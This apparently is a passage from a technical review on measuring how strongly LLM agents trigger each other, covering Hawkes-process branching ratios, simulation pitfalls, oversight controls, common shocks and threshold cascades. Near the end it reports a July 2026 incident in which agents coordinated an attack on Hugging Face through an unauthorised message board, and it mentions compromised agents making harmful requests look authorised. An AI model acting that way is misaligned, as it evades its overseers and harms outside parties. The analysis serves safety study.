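The largest cascades grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, close to the exponent of 0.82 that the researchers derive from extreme-value theory. This theory describes how the largest value grows as more values are drawn from the same distribution. Larger teams may therefore have larger maximum cascades because they produce more cascades, even if each event triggers no more than in a smaller team.

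The recorded links allow a direct estimate of λ if credit for a claim that merges several others is divided among its parents. The early generations are the most useful for this estimate because a finished cascade always has one fewer parent–child link than it has events. Its overall average number of links per event is therefore below 1, even if it grew rapidly until a limit stopped it.

### Simulated agents that respond too readily

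*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* compares agents with the people they imitate. The researchers gave agents the roles and email histories of people in two real networks: 149 people at Enron, an energy company, and 1,104 at the IETF, an internet standards body. In the basic version, the software activated each agent every three hours to reply, start a conversation or do nothing.

When the agents were given only their roles and histories, they started few conversations and activity died out. The researchers then let 10% of the accounts send their real historical messages at scheduled times. This kept the network active, but the simulated agents sent more messages than the real people had.

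These two results are compatible. The agents had a low background rate, and their replies could not sustain activity without outside messages, which suggests a branching ratio below 1 in those conditions. They could still reply more often than people do. The study compares message volumes and network patterns, not replies per message, so it gives no value for n. The researchers hypothesize that training models to be helpful makes them too responsive.

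The three-hour schedule also contributed to the error in reciprocity (the share of links with messages in both directions), which fell from 0.31 to 0.11 when the researchers replaced the schedule with a Hawkes process. How readily agents respond therefore depends partly on how often the software lets them.

The researchers set the excitation in this Hawkes process before running the simulation, so it doesn't measure the agents' behavior. They fitted self-excitation to human email from before the simulated period and set all excitation between agents to zero. An agent that sends a message becomes more likely to wake again because people's emails came in bursts. A Hawkes fit to the simulated log would partly recover these human values on the diagonal of the branching matrix. The off-diagonal entries would better reflect the agents' behavior, because the language model determines whether an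 agent replies, although the scheduler still affects when.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) also built excitation between agents into the scheduler in *POSIM*. They simulated three public controversies on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and used a Hawkes process to decide how many agents act in each ten-minute step. They gave outside news a much stronger and slower-fading effect than agents' own actions. The area under an excitation kernel αe^(−βt) is α/β, so choosing α and β largely determines the branching ratio before any agent has acted.

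The scheduler then selects agents based on their past activity, whether or not anyone has addressed them. One agent's post can therefore wake a second agent that never sees it. Zhang and colleagues report that the simulation reproduces the outbreak and decline of real controversies, but the preset times of outside events and the chosen decay rates already produce much of that pattern. *HawkesLLM* likewise draws its event times from a process fitted to human activity. A match between such a simulation and real data can support the chosen timing, but it doesn't show how strongly language-model agents trigger each other.

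### Apparent coupling without communication

A simulator can also create an apparent interaction effect by accident. In *The Contagion Tensor*, Liu (2026) audited a measure of how strongly agents' outputs affect each other. The measure calculates how far each agent's probabilities for a fixed set of answer categories are from equal, then divides the average distance in a given condition by the average for isolated agents that work with text. Liu interprets a value above 1 as amplified coupling and a value below 1 as agents' outputs becoming more alike.

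In the simulation, communicating agents scored 0.84 on average with text and 1.40 with images. The difference came from the one module that treated images differently, which added noise and a shift to each agent's output. When Liu switched it off, the average for images fell to 0.87. With the module on, agents that never communicated scored about 1.5, so the higher score did not depend on agents influencing each other.

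A small sample of five runs caused another false alarm in an earlier experiment, which gave a score of 3.3 for one text condition. The score was close to 1 with at least 15 runs and the same persona for every agent.

Liu also tested real models. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.72 with images and 1.02 with text, which Liu takes as support for the simulated image effect. But the reference condition uses text, so the images alone could have raised the score. Measuring what communication adds would require a comparison with isolated agents that see the same images.

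These scores measure shifts in probabilities, so they can't be converted to a branching ratio, n, but the same checks work for both. An analyst can estimate n after cutting the links between agents, switch off any component that might make the agents act together, and repeat the runs until the estimate is stable.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | Event | What counts as triggering | Data | Result | Main weakness |
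|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | an image on a theme | another agent posts on the theme within 48 hours | 90 themes | 4.13, or 1.4 before scaling | chance can produce adopters |
| *Behind the Prompt* | a reference to prompt injection | none counted; calculated from the share of agents that mention it | 12 days of Moltbook | 1.09 | cannot be below 1 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | a comment | a later comment on the same post | 7,032 comments by ten agents | 36–100% of comments | no comparison with chance |
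| *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* | a step in joint work | a recorded reference to an earlier claim | teams of 8–512 agents | size exponent of 2.22 | other processes give similar tails |
| *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* | an email | none counted; compares message volumes | two email networks | more messages than people sent | volume depends on the schedule |

These methods can give very different numbers for the same activity. Suppose 100 agents send 1,000 messages in 20 channels, with 50 messages in each. Recorded links show that earlier messages triggered 400 of them, so n is 0.4. Thirty agents mention spreadsheets at some point, so the formula in *Behind the Prompt* gives 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. Two agents take up a theme within 48 hours of its first appearance, so Shin's method gives 6. In each channel, every message except the last has another after it, so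 98% of messages get a follow-up if any later message counts as one.

A reproduction number for content also measures something different from a branching ratio for actions. Suppose ten agents each post only once an hour, on a timer. If one agent's subject soon spreads to the other nine, the subject's reproduction number is well above 1 at first, but the branching ratio n is 0 because there are no extra posts. Agents that thank each other for every message can have a high n without passing on any ideas.

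Counts of recorded replies are easier to compare. Eziz's Moltbook data give 0.65 replies per event for posts and comments together, and Shin's totals give 0.43 image replies per image. For comments alone, the Moltbook figures range from 0.05 to 0.13. A new result is best compared with the figure that uses the same unit. None of these figures comes from a Hawkes fit, so an estimate from event times alone may differ from them even if the agents behave the same way.

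### What a report of a branching ratio should state

- What counts as one event, with separate values for different types, such as posts and comments, and for agents' reactions to themselves.
- How the analyst linked events to their parents: by recorded links, a fitted model or closeness in time.
- The follow-up time, or the longest delay that the estimate includes.
- The number of events, agents and days, with an interval for n.
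- The model of background events, the tests of that model, and any timers, outside news or changes of instructions during the period.
- The value that the same method gives without triggering, for example with time-shifted copies of the log or with the links between agents cut.
- What the agents could read, including shared files and ranked feeds.
- The limits that could stop a cascade, such as daily caps, rate limits and the number of agents.
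- For a simulation, what decides when agents act, and which excitation values the researchers chose or took from human data.

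## What happens when agents prompt each other

The total rate is μ/(1 − n), so raising n from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles a group's activity for the same outside demand. That rise in n amounts to one extra reply for every ten turns. A change of model or prompt could therefore double an operator's costs even if people ask for no more than before.

As n rises, the number of turns on the busiest days grows faster than the daily average. With 2 requests per hour and a mean delay of five minutes, raising n from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the mean daily total from 240 turns to 480, but nearly triples the standard deviation, from about 77 to about 215. A day two standard deviations above the mean goes from about 390 turns to about 910.

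Bursts also last longer. With exponential delays, the extra intensity left by past events fades at the rate β, but the events it produces restore it at the rate nβ. On average, the excess shrinks at the rate β(1 − n), so

decay time = mean delay / (1 − n).

With a mean delay of one minute and n = 0.9, the decay time (the time the excess takes to fall to 37% of its starting level) is ten minutes. Suppose an outage makes people send 50 requests at the same moment. At n = 0.9, those requests lead to 500 turns in total. The extra rate starts at 45 turns per minute, then falls to about 17 after ten minutes and 2 after half an hour. At n = 0.5, the same requests lead to 100 turns, and the decay time is two minutes.

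### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a group of monitoring agents with n = 0.8 raises 1,000 alerts about a payment system. Earlier alerts prompted about 800 of them, and the other 200 or so are background events. If every triggered alert repeats the claim that prompted it, the 1,000 alerts contain about 200 separate judgements.

A simple count of alerts is even less informative than 200 judgements because cascades differ in size. One judgement may produce 50 alerts and another only one. If each alert gets equal weight, the variance of the result is 1/(1 − n)² times what it would be with independent alerts, or 25 times in this case. The 1,000 alerts are then only as informative as 40 independent ones. If 70% of them indicate a serious problem, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 independent alerts. Counting each cascade once reduces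 the error to about 3 points, but requires a log that records what triggered each alert.

These figures apply to agents that copy alerts without checking them. An agent that checks the payment records before repeating an alert adds new evidence, but n doesn't distinguish it from one that copies. The 200 background alerts may not be independent either. If they all come from agents that run on the same model and read the same faulty sensor, they may amount to a single observation.

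### Quiet trials above the threshold

Even at n = 1.2, as noted earlier, about 69% of cascades die out by themselves. To calculate this figure, let q be the probability that a cascade ends by itself. It ends exactly when the cascades of all the first event's children end, which has probability qᵏ if there are k children. Averaging over a Poisson-distributed number of children with mean n gives

q = e^(−n(1 − q)).

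For n above 1, the extinction probability is the solution below 1. At n = 1.2, it is about 0.69. If a tester injects three messages far enough apart that their cascades don't mix, all three cascades will die out with probability 0.69³, or about a third, so three quiet trials are weak evidence that a system is safe.

| n | Chance that one cascade dies out | Chance of three quiet trials | Trials after which an all-quiet result has less than a 5% chance |
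|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2 |

In live traffic, each request is another chance to start a cascade that would grow without limit. At n = 1.2 and 2 requests per hour, the first such cascade starts after about 1.6 hours on average.

Estimating n only from the cascades that die out can also give a false result. At n = 1.2, these cascades have the same distribution as those of a subcritical process with a branching ratio of nq, which is 0.82. An analyst who discards the cascades that a budget cut short will therefore estimate n at about 0.82.

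Uneven reply counts make quiet trials even more likely. In the gamma model that Meagher and Friel used for Reddit, a mean of 1.2 replies with ψ = 1 raises the extinction probability to 0.83, so three trials would all be quiet 58% of the time.

### What stops growth, and which controls change n

Besides the limits on context and communication mentioned earlier, a spending budget or a platform's rate limit can stop a growing cascade. Limited attention can do the same, because agents that answer a limited number of messages leave more unanswered as traffic grows. This may explain why the share of Moltbook posts with a comment fell sharply in February 2026.

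Limited attention can make a supercritical system look subcritical. Suppose an isolated message triggers 1.2 others, but this number falls linearly as traffic grows and reaches zero at 100 events per hour. With 2 background events per hour, traffic levels off at about 24 events per hour, where each event triggers about 0.92 others. The triggered share in a steady log is always below 1 because some of the events are background events. A measured value of 0.92 could therefore come from a subcritical system or from a supercritical one whose agents have limited attention. Injecting messages when there is little other traffic can distinguish the two.

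The table shows what common controls do to a system with n = 1.2.

| Control | Effect on n | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A third fewer recipients per message | falls to 0.8 | every cascade ends |
| A reviewer who refuses half of all replies | falls to 0.6 | every cascade ends |
| A budget for total turns | none until it runs out | the cascade grows, then stops |
| A rate limit for each agent | none until agents reach it | the cascade grows to a plateau |
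| A longer delay before delivery | none | the cascade grows more slowly |

The figure for fewer recipients assumes that the remaining readers are no more likely to reply, which may not hold if agents stay silent when they see that someone else has answered. Approval lowers n only if the reviewer refuses some replies. Refusing one in six would bring n from 1.2 down to 1, so the reviewer would have to refuse more than that. During a burst, a reviewer facing hundreds of requests may approve them all, which adds delay without reducing n.

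Budgets and rate limits cap costs, but they also affect useful work. If a runaway cascade uses up a shared budget, people's own requests have to wait. Separate budgets for background and triggered turns would avoid this, as long as the software records what triggered each turn.

Longer delays give people more time to intervene by slowing a growing cascade, but they don't stop it. With n = 1.2, the cascade doubles about every 3.5 minutes if the mean delay is one minute, and about every 35 minutes if the mean delay is ten minutes. A delay reduces n only if it changes how agents reply, for example if they use a single turn to answer all the messages that have piled up.

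The choice of controls also depends on who runs the other agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: systems run by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They conclude that a deploying organisation has fewer controls available to it in each successive setting.

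Even so, one organisation can sometimes break a loop by changing how its own agent responds. In the earlier two-agent example, both cross entries were 0.9 and the spectral radius (the counterpart of n for several agents) was 1.05. If one operator reduces its agent's response to the other from 0.9 to 0.5, the radius falls to 0.82. That operator cannot do this for a loop between two agents that other organisations run.

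### Common shocks and contagion

Changing how agents respond to each other doesn't prevent an outside cause from affecting many of them at once. In a preliminary paper from August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee model fleets of AI agents in which both problems occur: agents trigger each other, and outside causes affect many agents together. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper presents their own views. All their parameters are illustrative.

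A common shock might be a faulty update to a model that every agent uses. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing each day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day and rarely more than 20. If agents fail only because of a shared update that has a 1% chance of being faulty each day, the average is still ten per day, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in a hundred. Adding agents makes the proportion that fails each day more predictable when failures are independent, but a faulty shared update still causes every agent to fail.

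Nagaraj and Lee write the harm at agent k as

Hₖ = aₖS + Xₖ,

where S is the common shock, aₖ is the agent's exposure to it and Xₖ is harm that arises separately at that agent. Averaged over a large fleet, the Xₖ settle at their mean. The shock S has the same value for every agent, so averaging can't reduce it.

In the simulation, the mean harm per agent is 0.35, of which the shock contributes 0.05. Averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes, harm per agent stays at about 1.3 in a large fleet. Those outcomes contain practically all the shocks, so the shock contributes 1.0 there, 20 times its overall mean. Without the shock, the average over the worst 5% falls towards 0.30 as the fleet grows.

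Nagaraj and Lee model contagion between agents as a Hawkes process, which is stable only if its spectral radius is below 1. In their simplest case, an event at any of K agents directly triggers an average of η/K events at every agent, or η in total. The spectral radius is then η, and each agent's mean event rate is its background rate divided by 1 − η. Splitting the fleet into m equal groups that can't reach each other divides the radius by m, so splitting a fleet in two would reduce a radius of 1.5 to 0.75.

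That result depends on agents with half as many contacts triggering half as many events. If they redirect all their messages to their remaining contacts, and those contacts respond as readily as before, the radius stays at 1.5. The split also does not protect against a faulty update if both groups run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model before problems occur.

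Contagion can also amplify a common shock. If a shock triggers 100 agents and n is 0.8, the shock leads to 500 events on average. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar effect in a model without event times, where each agent's harm rises by λ times the average harm of its peers. Interaction then multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ).

If λ rises under stress, agents can move together even when they share no model, prompt or tool. If λ rose from 0.5 in calm periods to 0.8 in stressed ones, the multiplier would rise from 2 to 5. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

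Nagaraj and Lee cite a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow others when doing so was profitable. Nagaraj and Lee infer that responsiveness depends on the operator's instructions. If so, an n measured under one set of instructions may not apply under another.

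They also distinguish contagion through technical access from contagion through persuasion, in which a compromised agent makes a harmful request look authorised. Suppose a compromised agent spreads the problem to an average of 0.8 others through shared credentials and 0.4 through messages. Each number is below 1, but they add up to 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. Adding them assumes that an agent compromised by either route can spread the problem by both. Without that assumption, the larger of the two numbers determines whether an outbreak can grow.

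### When one prompt is not enough

The basic Hawkes model assumes that the effects of separate prompts add together, so it doesn't fit an agent that acts only after several prompts. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge the same limitation in their model of peer responses, which has no thresholds.

Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, study thresholds in human institutions such as banks and police departments. In their model, a person starts a harmful behaviour once the combined pressure from peers who already engage in it reaches the person's threshold, and then never stops. In one example, four peers can exert pressures of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on one person. If that person's threshold is 1.2, no single peer can make the person act, but the two strongest can together, with a combined pressure of 1.4.

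Harris and Topaz prove that no group of up to k people can start a cascade if, and only if, the k largest pressures on each person add up to less than that person's threshold. An institution can therefore withstand any single person's misconduct and still fail when two people misbehave at once.

Operators can create the same situation by telling agents to act only when others agree. Suppose 20 agents share a channel, and each raises an alarm if two others have done so within ten minutes. A tester could inject one alarm at a time, a hundred times, get no response, and estimate n as 0. But two alarms from different agents within ten minutes would set off the other 18.

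How often this happens depends strongly on traffic. If background alarms arrive independently at one per day, two fall within ten minutes of each other about once every 145 days. At one per hour, it happens about every 6.5 hours, so a 24-fold increase in alarms makes close pairs more than 500 times as frequent. An estimate of n from quiet periods could therefore be 0 even if the system produces several full cascades on its first busy day. A common shock is especially dangerous here because it can deliver several prompts at once.

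One remedy is to inject pairs of messages as well as single ones. If two messages sent close together produce clearly more than twice the response to one, the effects aren't additive. The analyst can also compare estimates of n from quiet and busy periods, although a common cause during busy periods could also make these estimates differ.

Average thresholds can mislead too, because groups with the same average can produce cascades of different sizes. Harris and Topaz compare two groups of ten people in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. The average threshold is 4.5 in both groups. In one group the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, so each person who acts triggers the next, and all ten end up acting. In the other, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the cascade stops at five.

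Higher thresholds make agents safer but harder to coordinate. If each agent must respond to some pair of peers with a combined influence of 0.8, two compromised peers can exert at least 0.8 on it in the worst case, and one can exert at least 0.4. Harris and Topaz assume that the influence needed for ordinary coordination also spreads harm. An operator could weaken this link by sending instructions through a separate, verified channel.

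### The counts from the July 2026 incident

Agents may also prompt each other in systems designed to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

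These counts show large-scale messaging between agents, but they alone don't give a branching ratio. They amount to about 58 messages or files per agent. If each agent's first item was a background event and earlier items triggered all the rest, the triggered share would be 98%. If each agent posted only because of its own task, the share triggered by interaction would be 0. The share of agents that joined the attack, 58%, doesn't show how much they prompted each other either, because agents with similar tasks may act similarly on their own.

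Other figures suggest that at least some of the activity came from agents prompting each other. Shivam reports that one agent issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those posted while it was active, and that agents receiving them often delegated further work. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled, nine had received assignments that traced back to this agent. If the sample was random, the 95% interval for that share runs from roughly 17% to 48%. The share measures how many agents this agent reached, not the average number of actions that each action triggered.

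To estimate n, an analyst would need the time and parent of each message, as well as the actions that agents took outside the board. The communication graph would also have to include the board, which was not part of the intended design.
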